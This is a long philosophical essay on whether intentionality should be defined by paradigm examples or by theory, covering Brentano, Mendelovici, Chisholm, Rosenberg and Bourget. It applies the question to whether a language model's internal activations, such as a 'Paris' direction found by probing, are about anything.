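# Defining intentionality by example or by theory, and whether AI representations are about anything

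## What intentionality is, and what a language model's internal states are

Intentionality is the feature of a mental state by which it is of or about something, or represents that something is the case. A thought about Paris has it, and so does the belief that grass is green. Philosophers also call it "aboutness", and they have argued for a century and a half over what it is and which things have it. For most of that time they argued about people, animals and the marks people make on paper. They now also argue about the patterns of activity inside large language models, the text-processing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

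Suppose a researcher finds activity in a model that rises whenever a text mentions Paris. The activity might be about the city, about the word "Paris", or about nothing, just as a puddle isn't about the rain that filled it. If the activity also rises at "the French capital" and stays low when the text concerns the Trojan prince Paris, it probably isn't about the word. But these checks don't show whether it is about the city or about nothing, because a state could respond very selectively to mentions of a city without being about the city. To decide that, we need to know what it is for a state to be about something.

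### Brentano's passage, and borrowed aboutness

Someone who thinks of Paris may be thinking about a place a thousand miles away. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of Italy has a false belief about Paris, though the same belief about Rome would be true. A child who thinks that Santa Claus is jolly is thinking something, although there is no Santa Claus. A character in Bourget and Mendelovici's (2023) dialogue, *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, argues that this thought differs from the thought that Pegasus is jolly, so neither can simply be a thought of nothing.

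The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* connects the word "intentionality" with the Latin *tendere* and the picture of the mind as a bow that can be aimed at different targets. The word has little to do with intending. An intention, such as an intention to buy milk, is one kind of intentional state, and beliefs, hopes and fears are others.

Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, in a short passage of his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He claimed that every mental phenomenon contains something as its object, though different kinds do so in different ways. We affirm or deny something in judgement, love something in love, and desire something in desire. He held that no physical phenomenon has anything like this, so we can define the mental by it. He called this feature "intentional inexistence", and readers still dispute whether he meant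 that the object exists in the mind or that it need not exist.

In 1911 Brentano returned to the puzzle of how someone can think of a thing that doesn't exist. If one thing is larger than another, or causes another, both must exist. When a person thinks of something, only the person must exist. If she correctly denies that a thing exists, for example, she is thinking of something that doesn't exist. Brentano suggested that thinking of something might therefore be only "quasi-relational".

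Brentano's claim that only minds have intentionality matters for the Paris activity, because the question of whether that activity is about anything would become a question about minds. Textor, in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality*, argues that philosophers misread the claim when they take it to be true by the meaning of the word "mental". On any reading, the claim faces an obvious difficulty, because the printed sentence "Paris is in France" is about Paris but is not a mental state.

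The usual reply is that the sentence gets its aboutness from people, who use ink marks to express what they think. Bourget and Mendelovici call intentionality original if it does not depend on other instances of intentionality, and derived if it does. They leave open whether derived intentionality is really intentionality. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two, on the ground that the supposedly original kind is itself a product of natural selection. The distinction matters to those who accept it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* says that if someone established original intentionality in a computer, it would be natural to say that the computer had a mind.

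A model's printed output could well have borrowed intentionality. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report a view of this sort from Lederman and Mahowald, on which the outputs inherit meaning from the human writing in the training data. The activity inside the model is a harder case, because nobody produces it to communicate and nobody reads it until a researcher looks for it. If she labels some of that activity "Paris" in her notes, the label is about Paris because her thought is, but this does not make the activity itself about Paris.

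### Content and vehicle, truth and reference

Philosophers use "content" for what an intentional state represents and "vehicle" for the physical item that carries the content, such as a pattern of neural firing, a line of ink or a pattern of activation in a model. A spoken sentence and a printed one can share a content, and one string of letters can carry different contents. "Gift", for example, means a present in English and poison in German. So a complete physical description of a vehicle may not be enough to identify its content. A researcher can read every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a living brain, and still not know whether the Paris activity is about anything.

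One can use the word "content" without taking a view of what contents are. Bourget and Mendelovici's definition leaves open whether the content of a thought about Paris is Paris itself, an abstract object, or a feature of the thinker's mind.

Some mental states represent something as being the case, and others apparently don't. *Propositionalism without propositions, objectualism without objects* (Mendelovici 2017) contrasts the belief that grass is green with the state of loving Eleni, whose content seems to be simply Eleni. Philosophers dispute whether every state of the second kind really has a full claim as its content. Only a content that something is the case has a truth condition, which is how the world must be for it to be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is true if and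 only if that particular man is a Socialist, even if she has never seen him.

The Paris activity seems more like the love of Eleni. When it rises, it at most picks out a city, without representing anything as true of it. It could also be read as a very small claim, that this text mentions Paris, which would give it a truth condition. Finding a state with the content that Paris is the capital of France would be a different and more impressive result.

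Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing in the world it picks out. "Venus", "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" all refer to one planet. In *Intentionality*, Segal treats the referent of an expression as what the expression contributes to making sentences true or false, so swapping one of these names for another should never turn a true sentence false. It usually doesn't, but it can in reports of belief. Ava may believe that Hesperus is shining and not believe that Phosphorus is, because she doesn't know that both names belong to the same planet. The two names seem to differ in content even though they share a referent, and "Santa Claus" has a content without having a referent at all. Anyone who holds that content is just reference has to explain both cases.

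### Defining a word and finding out what a thing is

A lexicographer who defines "gold" and a chemist who discovers the definition of gold are doing different jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains the difference using John Locke's distinction between nominal and real essence. The nominal essence of gold is what people mean by the word, which is something yellow, heavy, malleable and fusible. Finding its real essence requires studying the metal to learn what inner constitution those qualities depend on.

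In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) uses the example of water to explain how the two jobs connect. Somebody in 1750 who knows nothing of hydrogen and oxygen points to a glass and says that the liquid in it is called water. She has tied the word to that liquid and to anything that is the same liquid. Science has to determine what makes something the same liquid, and this may take any amount of investigation. On Putnam's account, when chemists later found that water is H2O, they learned what people had been pointing at and did not change what the word meant. So a speaker in 1750 who called a perfect look-alike "water" was mistaken if its chemistry was different, even though no one alive then could have shown it.

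A definition given by pointing can fail. If the glass happens to hold gin, the speaker does not want her definition of "water" to stand, because she assumed that the liquid in front of her was the same as most of what she and her neighbours called water.

People can talk about a thing long before they have a theory of it, and the theory need not give the sense of the word. "Water is H2O" is true of all water, yet many people understand the word "water" without ever having heard the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* draws the general conclusion that what a kind is and what its name means are separate questions.

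A speaker might instead define water by a theory, as the cold and wet member of the four elements. After learning modern chemistry, she would have to conclude that there is no water, only a compound that fills the lakes. Almost nobody would say that, which is some evidence that the meaning of "water" never depended on such a theory. But her case shows how much the choice of definition matters, since a speaker who defined water by example would learn from the same chemistry what water is.

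Philosophers of intentionality face the same choice. Some define it by example, as Mendelovici does when she ties the word to a feature that people notice in their own thoughts and want to describe with words like "of" and "about". Others define it by a theory, so that a state has intentionality only if it plays a certain role, for instance by having a truth condition, referring to something or explaining behaviour. Eliminativists, in the sense that matters here, deny that anything has intentional content, and so deny that there is anything to define. (Eliminative materialists such as Paul Churchland are best known for a narrower claim, that there are no beliefs and desires.)

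### How a language model turns text into numbers

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with a numerical weight on each connection between them. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then maps each token to a vector, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. This initial vector doesn't depend on context, so "Paris" has the same vector in a travel guide, where it names the city, as in a translation of the *Iliad*, where it names the Trojan prince.

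Each layer of the network then updates the vector of every token, partly through a mechanism called attention. For each token, attention computes a weighted combination of information from other tokens, with more weight on those that matter more in the context. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the vector at "it" to take up information from "class". In the same way, the vector at "Paris" can take up information from "Eiffel" or from "Helen", so after a few layers it is no longer the same in the travel guide and the *Iliad*. These vectors are the model's internal states. The model computes them afresh for each text, whereas its weights stay fixed after training.

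From the vectors in the last layer the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next given all the ones so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, the model should give "be" a high value. In training, an algorithm measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on sample prompts with good responses and on human rankings of its answers to make it a usable chatbot.

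The main part of this training lowers an error score on tokens and contains no instruction to keep track of a city in France. It doesn't follow that the model's internal states can only be about tokens. Millière and Buckner describe what they call the redescription fallacy, in which people reason that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and so it cannot reason. This treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner have abilities such as reasoning in mind, but the same mistake is just as easy to make about aboutness. Researchers have to examine the model to find out what training produced inside it.

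### What engineers call a representation

When they look, they often look for directions. A vector of a thousand numbers marks a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space amounts to a recipe for weighting the numbers. If *h* is the vector at some token and *d* is the direction, the score along *d* is

*h* · *d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*d*ₙ

If this score is high where a text mentions Paris and low elsewhere, many researchers would call *d* the model's representation of Paris. According to Millière and Buckner, people in machine learning often use "representation" for any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input, or that merely mediates between one layer and the next.

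Saying that a model's internal activity represents Paris because it correlates with mentions of Paris is harmless as shorthand, but it is weak evidence that the activity is about Paris, because correlations are easy to find. The same activity will also correlate, a little less tightly, with mentions of France, capital cities and museums, and correlation alone doesn't establish which of these the activity is about, if any.

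A worse problem is that correlation alone can't distinguish errors from correct representations. Smoke correlates with fire but can't be mistaken about it, as a belief can. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by a fly and occasionally by a bee. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog has never been wrong. The same problem arises for the Paris activity. If it rises one day in response to the name of the Trojan prince, that could be an error, or the activity could have been about the-city-or-the-prince all along. We can't tell which from a record of correlations, however long.

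A correlation between a model's internal activity and some property does not show that the model uses that activity, because a vector can contain information that later layers don't use. Researchers test for correlation with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the internal states. They test for use with an intervention, in which they alter a state during processing and observe the output. But Millière and Buckner hold that even a state that passes both tests may be only a link in a causal chain, unless some theory supplies a standard by which the state could be correct or incorrect.

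The engineers' label leaves open whether the Paris activity is about anything. To answer that question, one first has to choose a definition of intentionality, by example or by theory. The next step is to work out what that definition assumes, especially about truth and reference, and whether a person could accept it and still deny that anything has intentionality. One then needs evidence about what the activity carries information about and how the model's later layers use it. After that, one can apply each definition to the same activity and compare the results. If two definitions still give different results when all the evidence is in, the difference is due to the definitions, and another experiment on the model won't resolve it.

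## Defining intentionality by pointing to examples

A philosopher who wants to define intentionality by example has to get readers to attend to their own minds, because nobody can point to the aboutness of a thought as they could to a glass of water. Mendelovici does this in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), in a definition that Woodward quotes in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*. She begins with central examples, or paradigm cases, in which we sometimes notice a feature of our own minds by introspection and feel tempted to describe it with words such as "about", "of", "represent" or "saying something". She defines intentionality as that feature.

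Bourget and Mendelovici offer three examples: seeing an empty beer bottle on the table, daydreaming about a Justin Bieber concert, and thinking that Justin Bieber is your favourite artist. Each state has many features. Seeing the bottle lasts a certain time, begins with light reaching the retina, and perhaps comes with some disappointment that the bottle is empty. It also seems to be *of* a bottle, which is the feature Mendelovici wants to pick out.

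### What the clauses do

The first clause excludes anything about an experience that we can learn only by measurement or inference, such as what happens at the retina. It also ties the word "intentionality" to something people already know first-hand. If a scientist finds a property of brain states that explains behaviour very well, she has found out what intentionality is only if that property turns out to be the feature people notice.

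But people notice many other things in themselves, such as the throb of a headache or how tired they feel. The second clause narrows the definition to things we want to describe as being "of" or "about" something. Someone looking at a bottle wants to say that her experience is of a bottle, but she rarely wants to say that her tiredness is about anything.

The definition needs introspection as well as grammar. Textor collects cases in which the same constructions describe things that aren't mental. An infection can be of the ear, and an eclipse can be of the sun. Whoever loves must love something, as Brentano pointed out, but whoever digests must also digest something. A definition based on grammar alone would therefore count digestion as intentional. The introspection clause excludes these cases, because nobody finds an eclipse or a digestive process by introspecting.

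Mendelovici can use "about" and "of" to identify a feature without claiming that these words describe it accurately, because being "tempted" to describe something in a certain way doesn't make the description right. Similarly, someone could define "sunrise" as the daily event that people are tempted to describe as the sun rising. This definition would pick out a real event, even though it is the Earth that moves. Mendelovici rejects the view that intentionality is a relation between a mental state and a content that exists apart from it, and "about" sounds like the name of a relation. If her definition (p. 6) had endorsed the word, it would have ruled out her own theory.

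The word "sometimes" also means that a state can have the feature when nobody notices it. A driver who gets home on autopilot presumably saw the road, even if he wasn't attending to the fact that he saw it. According to Woodward, Mendelovici thinks the driver's perceptions were most likely conscious and that he was unaware of having them.

### Superficial character and deep nature

A person who thinks that grass is green can tell that she is thinking this and not that snow is white. Mendelovici calls what she can tell the thought's superficial character, meaning the features that mark it as a thought with that content. Its deep nature is what the thought really is, metaphysically. The candidates that Stratman (2021) gives in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality by Angela Mendelovici* include a state that tracks something in the environment, a relation to an abstract object or to a set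 of possible worlds, and just a way that the thinker's own mind is. She can't find out which it is by introspecting, just as she can't find out that water is H2O by drinking it.

Superficial character can still count against a theory of deep nature. Such a theory has implications for what a given state represents, and Mendelovici thinks we can check them by introspecting the state and by looking at the part it plays in a person's reasoning and behaviour. She relies heavily on the case of colour. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, the property their visual system tracks is roughly how the tomato's skin reflects light of different wavelengths. On a tracking theory, that's what their experience represents. But they notice a simple, vivid red, and nothing about wavelengths. Mendelovici concludes that the theory assigns the experience the wrong content.

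A tracking theorist could answer that the experience represents the reflectance property without revealing it as a reflectance property, much as people who know no chemistry can think about H2O by thinking about water. Both sides could accept Mendelovici's definition, which is some evidence that it doesn't settle the dispute in advance. But Stratman points out that much of Mendelovici's case for her own theory depends on the definition and on the distinction between superficial character and deep nature. A critic who thinks that introspection tells us very little about content will object to that distinction before even considering the tomato example.

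Woodward describes the definition as a middle way between two other kinds. The first kind consists of glosses such as "aboutness" and "directedness", which are too uninformative. Another metaphor won't help a reader who doesn't already know why a thought is "of" something in a way that an infection isn't. The second kind mentions the role of mental states in everyday explanations of behaviour, the posits of cognitive science, successful action, or truth and reference. Mendelovici thinks these definitions include too much, because they might pick out something other than the feature we notice. She also wants to argue that intentionality by itself doesn't play some of the roles philosophers assign to it, which she could hardly do if those roles were part of the word's meaning.

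Mendelovici's co-author Bourget has often defined intentionality in his own work as a relation to propositions, one that can hold even when the proposition is false. In *Consciousness and Intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2018) set that definition aside because they want to discover the nature of something people observe in themselves, and a definition that assumed a view of that nature would beg the question.

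### Which examples, and whether they favour a theory

Mendelovici and Bourget use only thoughts and visual experiences as their paradigm cases. They leave out standing beliefs, such as the belief that grass is green, which a person has even in dreamless sleep. People can't observe standing beliefs by introspection as directly as passing thoughts, and Mendelovici and Bourget think it better to base the definition on the most observable cases.

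Stratman worries about beliefs that we hold without thinking about them, such as his belief that he needs to pick up his daughter from school at 3 pm. For most of the day, this belief guides what he does without running through his mind. On Mendelovici's theory, it has genuine intentionality only while it does run through his mind, so its intentionality seems to come and go. Stratman suspects that the definition is biased towards this result, or else that the whole dispute is only about words.

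The first suspicion seems to me to blame the wrong thing.

Leaving standing beliefs out of the examples used to define intentionality doesn't exclude them from it, just as defining "horse" by pointing to the horses in one field doesn't exclude the horses in the next. Standing beliefs are intentional if they have the same nature as the examples. Mendelovici excludes them because of her further theory that intentionality is a form of consciousness.

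The suspicion that the dispute is verbal has more merit. Mendelovici allows that standing beliefs represent in a derived way, and in *Reply to Philip Woodward's Review of The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2019) she grants that whether this counts as intentionality depends on how one first defines the word. She adds that derived and underived representation would still differ even if everyone called both "intentionality", because there may be no definite answer to whether someone has a particular derived content, and derived contents need not play any interesting role in a person's psychology.

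Bourget and Mendelovici name three other philosophers who define intentionality by paradigm cases: Uriah Kriegel in 2011, Karen Neander in 2017 and Nicholas Shea in 2022. The three hold different theories. Kriegel traces intentionality to conscious experience. In *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander defends a form of teleosemantics for sensory and perceptual representations. Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Shea also explains content partly by what evolution and learning have shaped a system to do, and he focuses on the unconscious representations that cognitive scientists posit. So a philosopher can start from examples and still arrive at a theory that doesn't appeal to consciousness.

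The choice of examples can still bias the inquiry. If every example is a conscious state, consciousness becomes a candidate for their shared nature. Adding the early stages of visual processing, which nobody is aware of, would count against that idea from the start. Conscious thoughts and experiences are probably the fairest examples to start with, because nearly everyone who believes in intentionality accepts them, whereas including early vision would beg the question against theories like Mendelovici's. But then the fact that all the examples are conscious results from how philosophers chose them, and it shouldn't be treated as a discovery about intentionality.

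Even the example of seeing a bottle is open to dispute. In *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021), David Papineau argues, in words that Mendelovici quotes, that "sensory consciousness is one thing and sensory representation another". He thinks the conscious side of seeing consists in qualities of the person who sees. If he is right, the two clauses of the definition could pick out different things when someone sees a bottle. She would notice a quality of herself by introspection, but the word "of" would properly apply to something else. A defender of the definition could rely on thoughts alone, where this worry is weaker, but would lose half of the examples.

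### Whether Brentano was a forerunner

On Textor's reading, Brentano used much the same method in 1874. Brentano held that we can't explain every concept by breaking it into simpler ones. Someone who has never seen a colour can't learn what red is from a definition, and he thought the same was true of the mental. So he began with a long list of examples, including hearing a sound, feeling warmth, doubting, remembering, and emotions from joy to despair. He talked of "direction toward an object" only after giving these examples.

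Textor compares Brentano's phrases to the advice of a wine taster. To get a novice to notice something distinctive in a glass of Sylvaner, the taster may ask whether she gets hay in the nose. He hopes the word will draw her attention to something she is already tasting, though he doesn't believe there is hay in the wine. If Brentano's phrases work like this, they serve the same purpose as Mendelovici's second clause, and it's no objection to Brentano that a thought of Pegasus has no object to be directed at.

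Brentano, though, was mainly trying to define the mental. Kriegel, in *Brentano's Concept of Mind*, suggests that Brentano treated "mental" much as later philosophers treat "water". On this reading, we first identify mental phenomena as the ones we meet in inner perception, and then discover that their underlying nature is intentionality. Intentionality here corresponds to H2O, whereas in Mendelovici's definition it corresponds to the liquid in the glass, whose nature nobody knows yet.

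They also seem to disagree about how much introspection reveals. Textor's Brentano thinks we learn the nature of intentionality by attending to our mental acts, but not whether it depends on physical facts. Kriegel, in *The Epistemology of Intentionality*, doubts that the evidence for this reading is strong. The reading rests mainly on two passages that Brentano didn't publish, and the editor of one of them says that Brentano's student Alfred Kastil composed it from drafts twenty years after Brentano's death. Kriegel considers the possibility that inner perception only shows us *which* phenomenon intentionality is and that we need theory to learn its nature, which would make Brentano's position very like Mendelovici's. He prefers a compromise in which inner perception gives us an incomplete grasp of intentionality's nature, which we complete by distinguishing the act, its object and the attitude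 involved.

Seron (2015), in *Defining Intentionality*, reads Brentano as also holding that intentionality is something that appears in experience, which makes experience part of its definition. Mendelovici's definition uses experience to identify intentionality but leaves open whether intentionality requires experience. So Brentano anticipated her method, but he probably didn't share her neutrality on that question.

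### How pointing can fail

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines somebody explaining the word "two" by pointing at two nuts. The learner might think "two" is a name for those nuts, and the mistake would show only when he refused to apply the word to two pears. Similarly, two people who learn "intentionality" from examples could agree about the bottle, the daydream and the thought, but disagree about a melancholy mood. One person might count the mood as intentional because it is conscious, as the examples are, while the other might exclude it because it isn't about anything. If they agree on all the facts about the mood, they are probably using the word for different features.

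Wittgenstein also remarks that saying "this *number* is called two" helps, because the learner then knows what sort of thing to look for. Mendelovici's second clause helps in the same way, and a defender can add contrasting examples. Kriegel compares hoping for ice cream with hoping for a holiday, which are the same attitude with different objects. Hoping for ice cream and liking ice cream have the same object but are different attitudes. Someone who works through a few such pairs is unlikely to confuse what a hope is for with how strong it is.

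These contrasts work less well for separating intentionality from consciousness. As Kriegel notes, if every experience has intentionality, we can't compare an experience that has it with one that doesn't. He likens intentionality to the hum of an air conditioner, which people tend to notice when it stops. Consciousness is also present in every experience. A defender of the definition may reply that she doesn't have to separate the two yet, because whether they are one thing or two is a question about their deep nature. That seems right, but then two people who accept the definition may be attending to different things without being able to tell.

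The examples might also have no single nature. People had called certain green stones "jade" for centuries when a nineteenth-century chemist found that they were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Intentionality would present a similar case if investigators explained the aboutness of seeing a bottle in one way and the aboutness of a daydream in quite another. Bourget and Mendelovici's character Abstractus argues against a split like this between thoughts about real things and thoughts about unreal ones. Thoughts about Santa Claus and Justin Bieber seem alike in introspection and play similar parts in inference and behaviour, so he sees no independent reason to give them different natures. This is a reasonable presumption, though not much more, since jadeite and nephrite look alike too. If investigators did find a split, we could keep the definition, just as people kept the word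 "jade". There would be two kinds of intentionality, and a new case would have to resemble one of them to count as intentional.

A more drastic possibility is that the examples share no feature to point at. Travellers in a desert may see a mirage and name the lake, but the name refers to nothing. A good explanation of why people report noticing aboutness would be evidence for this possibility if it mentioned no feature common to the examples. Bourget and Mendelovici would answer, much as they do about Santa Claus and Pegasus, that hallucinating a full beer bottle differs from hallucinating an octopus wrapped around one's arm, and that we can tell the difference although neither thing is there. This reply relies on introspection, so it won't persuade someone such as Alex Rosenberg, who denies that introspection shows what it seems to show.

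A defender can also appeal to the word "tempted". If the travellers had used their name for whatever they were seeing that tempted them to say "lake", it would have named a patch of refracted light. Mendelovici's definition works the same way, so it will rarely fail to name something. But "intentionality" might then name a feature that isn't aboutness in any ordinary sense, just as the refracted light wasn't a lake. In that case, everyone would have intentionality in Mendelovici's sense even though nobody's thoughts were about anything, and an eliminativist could accept that.

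Finally, each person can introspect only her own examples. Wittgenstein imagines a group of people who each have a box and call whatever is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, so the contents could all be different, or some boxes could be empty, and people would still use the word in the same way. Two wine tasters can at least drink from the same bottle. It would be worrying if nothing could ever count as finding out that two people meant different features by "intentionality".

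The defender's best answer is that the examples are less private than the beetles. Anyone can set up the situation with the bottle on the table, and what people think affects what they infer and do, which others can observe. This is the second of Mendelovici's two checks, and it can reveal when someone has misidentified what she is thinking about. Two people who agree on every such check may still have noticed different features. But the same is true of pain, and few people conclude from this that we can't talk about pain.

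Textor describes a man, Franz, who knows all the physical facts about mental acts from studying brain scans but has never attended to his own mental life. Textor thinks that when Franz finally does, he notices something new. For a defender of ostension, this is the reason to start with introspection, since Franz could not have learned from scans which feature the word "intentionality" refers to. A sceptic about private examples will reply that what Franz noticed is like the beetle in Wittgenstein's box, a private object that cannot give a public word its meaning.

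### States that nobody can introspect

A definition that begins with introspection can still cover states that nobody can introspect. Kriegel says that we might first identify horses as the tall, rideable mammals we know from perception. A newborn foal is neither tall nor rideable, but it is a horse because it has the same underlying nature as the animals that fit the description. In the same way, a state has intentionality if it shares the underlying nature of the examples, even if nobody can introspect it and nobody is tempted to say that it is about anything.

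Mendelovici's treatment of unconscious processing is an example. She holds that most of the unconscious states that cognitive scientists describe, such as those in early vision, track things and play roles in processing but have no intentionality. In her reply to Woodward, she excludes them because she thinks she has shown that tracking and functional roles are not enough for intentionality in anything that has them, not simply because nobody can introspect them. A philosopher unconvinced by her arguments against tracking theories could keep her definition and count these states as intentional.

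The Paris activity in a language model is in the same position. A researcher can't introspect it. The model may print "I am thinking about Paris", but that doesn't help, because its training text contains many sentences like that, and it could produce the words whether or not it had detected anything in itself. Two researchers could accept Mendelovici's definition and still disagree about the activity. One might hold that human thoughts are about things because of what they track and what learning selected them to do, and then look for the same features in the model. The other might hold that human thoughts are about things because they are conscious, and count the activity as being about Paris only if the model is conscious too. The definition identifies the human feature they are both trying to explain, but it doesn't settle whether the model has that feature.

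## Defining intentionality by a theory

A theoretical definition gives a condition for being intentional. Anyone can then check whether a state meets it, even a state that nobody can introspect, like the Paris activity.

### Chisholm's marks

In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm looked for such a condition in the sentences people use to report mental states. He proposed three marks of these sentences. His later paper *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984) describes a man who mistakenly believes that exactly one person is persecuting him and that this person is diabolical. If we call the man Tom, the report "Tom believes that his persecutor is diabolical" can illustrate all three marks.

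The first mark is that neither "Tom believes that his persecutor is diabolical" nor its negation implies that Tom has a persecutor, or that he doesn't. The second is that replacing "his persecutor" with another description of the same man can make a true report false. If Tom's persecutor is his dentist, whom Tom considers a saint, then "Tom believes that his dentist is diabolical" is false. The third is that neither the report nor its negation implies the clause after "that", which here says that the persecutor is diabolical.

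"Tom shook hands with his persecutor" is different. It implies that there is a persecutor, and it stays true if we put "his dentist" instead. In logical notation, an ordinary sentence *F*(*a*) about a thing *a* permits two inferences:

from *F*(*a*) and *a* = *b*, infer *F*(*b*)

from *F*(*a*), infer that there is an *x* such that *F*(*x*)

Reports of belief can block both. Philosophers call sentences that block them "intensional", with an *s*, a word often confused with "intentional".

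The marks belong to sentences, so a false sentence can have them. "The kettle believes that the milkman is late" has them, even though kettles don't have beliefs. A researcher can use Chisholm's marks to classify the claim that some activity in a model represents that Paris is in France, but not to find out whether the claim is true. For the same reason, people with opposite views of the mind can accept the marks. Chisholm argued that nobody could restate reports of belief in the vocabulary of behaviour, and took this to support Brentano's claim that intentionality distinguishes the mental. W. V. Quine agreed that such reports could not be restated this way. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that anyone who believes the world is wholly physical should conclude that talk of intentionality is baseless.

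The marks also fit sentences that have nothing to do with minds, which is a bigger problem. It is necessarily true that eight is greater than seven. There are eight planets, but it isn't necessarily true that the number of planets is greater than seven, because the solar system might have formed with six. So replacing "eight" with "the number of planets" turns a truth into a falsehood, even though both terms refer to the same number. The third mark fits "It is likely that the bridge will collapse", since neither this sentence nor its negation implies that the bridge will collapse.

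Swapping two phrases for the same thing can turn a true statement false even when the statement describes a compass, which nobody thinks has a mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, polar bears happen to live at the North Pole. A compass carries information about where the Pole is, because a law of nature connects the needle with it. No law connects the needle with the bears, so the compass doesn't carry information about where they live. We therefore can't replace "the North Pole" with "the place where polar bears live" when we say what the compass carries information about.

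The marks also exclude some standard examples of intentionality. Émile Ajar was a pen name of the novelist Romain Gary, so anyone who saw Gary in the street saw Ajar, whether or not she knew it. She also couldn't have seen him if he hadn't existed. The report that she saw him therefore has none of the marks, yet seeing a bottle is a standard example of intentionality. A defender of the marks could reply that this kind of seeing isn't intentional, but he would then be using the marks to correct the examples, and he would need a reason to trust the marks more than the examples. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that intensionality can't supply a purely logical criterion of intentionality.

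By 1984 Chisholm was instead explaining language through three intentional concepts that he left undefined (attributing, considering and endeavouring). On this approach the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts directed at horses.

### Rosenberg's working test

Alex Rosenberg denies that anything has content, but he still uses the second mark. In a 2015 paper on the genealogy of content, he wants something close to an operational definition of intentionality, so that the parties to the debate don't talk past each other. He proposes to treat the failure of substitution in the description of a state as "the minimal mark of content". Substitution fails when exchanging two terms for the same thing, or two predicates true of the same things, can make a true description false. He calls this opacity.

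Rosenberg concedes that some mental states aren't opaque and that some things other than mental states are. He also worries that talk of terms and predicates fits sentences better than thoughts, so he borrows the words "topic" and "comment" from Fred Dretske. If I think that the bird in front of me is a crow, the bird is my topic and being a crow is my comment on it. On Rosenberg's account, a thought with a topic has content, and it can hardly have a topic without making at least a minimal comment. Later, though, he allows that the brain states an animal uses to predict behaviour could have topics and comments without being opaque, and says that in that case they don't involve content. So whether a state has content seems to depend mostly on whether it is opaque.

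Ava's belief that Hesperus is shining passes the test, since she doesn't believe that Phosphorus is shining, even though both names refer to Venus. A sunflower's tracking of the light presumably fails it, because the flower tracks the same light however we describe it. Rosenberg adds that nothing can fool the sunflower, and that it becomes natural to speak of content only where mistakes are possible.

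Rosenberg offers opacity as a test that all sides could accept, but it isn't quite neutral. It requires content to be fine-grained enough to distinguish descriptions that fit exactly the same things, and he argues that natural selection and learning can't produce such content. Suppose a man sees a currawong, an Australian bird that looks like a crow, and never meets another. Rosenberg thinks nothing in the man's history could determine whether he falsely believes there is a crow in front of him or truly believes there is either a crow or a currawong. A philosopher with a looser standard might reply that the man's state is about the bird anyway. Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne, whom Rosenberg is answering, accept a basic kind of intentionality that is directed at things but has no content. Using opacity as the test rules out that position from the start.

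### A relation to something that may not be a fact

Bourget's structural definition applies to states themselves. It defines intentionality as a non-factive relation to a content, which means that someone can stand in the relation *R* to a content *p* without *p* being a fact:

"*S* bears *R* to *p*" does not entail *p*

Believing meets the definition because a belief can be false, and so does hallucinating that there is a full beer bottle on the table when there isn't. Knowing does not meet it, since nobody can know that Cicero denounced Catiline unless he did, although anyone who knows this presumably also believes it. The definition also excludes smoke, because on the account of information that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Dretske, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one.

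Taken literally, though, the definition includes too much. A bloodstained glove can make it likely that the butler is guilty even if he is innocent, so the glove stands in a non-factive relation to the claim that he is guilty. Bourget would have to say which non-factive relation he means, and it is hard to see how he could do so without mentioning minds or pointing to examples. If the content has to be a claim, the definition may also exclude the love of Eleni, and the Paris activity for the same reason.

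Bourget's definition also requires intentionality to be a relation, and Mendelovici denies that it is one. If she is right about the nature of thought, nobody has intentionality in Bourget's sense, although everyone has it in hers. In their dialogue, Bourget and Mendelovici call the choice between their definitions "purely terminological". That seems right, because Bourget could accept her definition and then argue that the feature she points to is a relation of this kind. They would then both call that feature intentionality, but still disagree about its nature.

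### The role of beliefs and desires

Ava goes to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some in it. People often explain one another's behaviour this way, and some philosophers regard the generalisations behind these explanations as a theory, which they call folk psychology. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) examine the view that "belief" and "desire" are theoretical terms of this common-sense theory, as "electron" is a term of physics.

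David Lewis showed how a theory can define its own terms. We write the whole theory as one long sentence and replace "belief" and "desire" with variables:

belief and desire = the *x* and *y* such that *T*(*x*, *y*)

Here, one clause of *T* is that an *x* that there is milk in the fridge usually comes from seeing milk there and, together with a *y* for milk, tends to produce a trip to the fridge. Beliefs and desires are whatever states play the roles of *x* and *y*. A philosopher can then define an intentional state as one that plays such a role.

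This definition includes the belief that guides Stratman to his daughter's school at 3 pm, even when he isn't thinking about it. It excludes the early stages of visual processing, because common sense doesn't include them. It doesn't specify what intentional states are made of, so a machine could have them.

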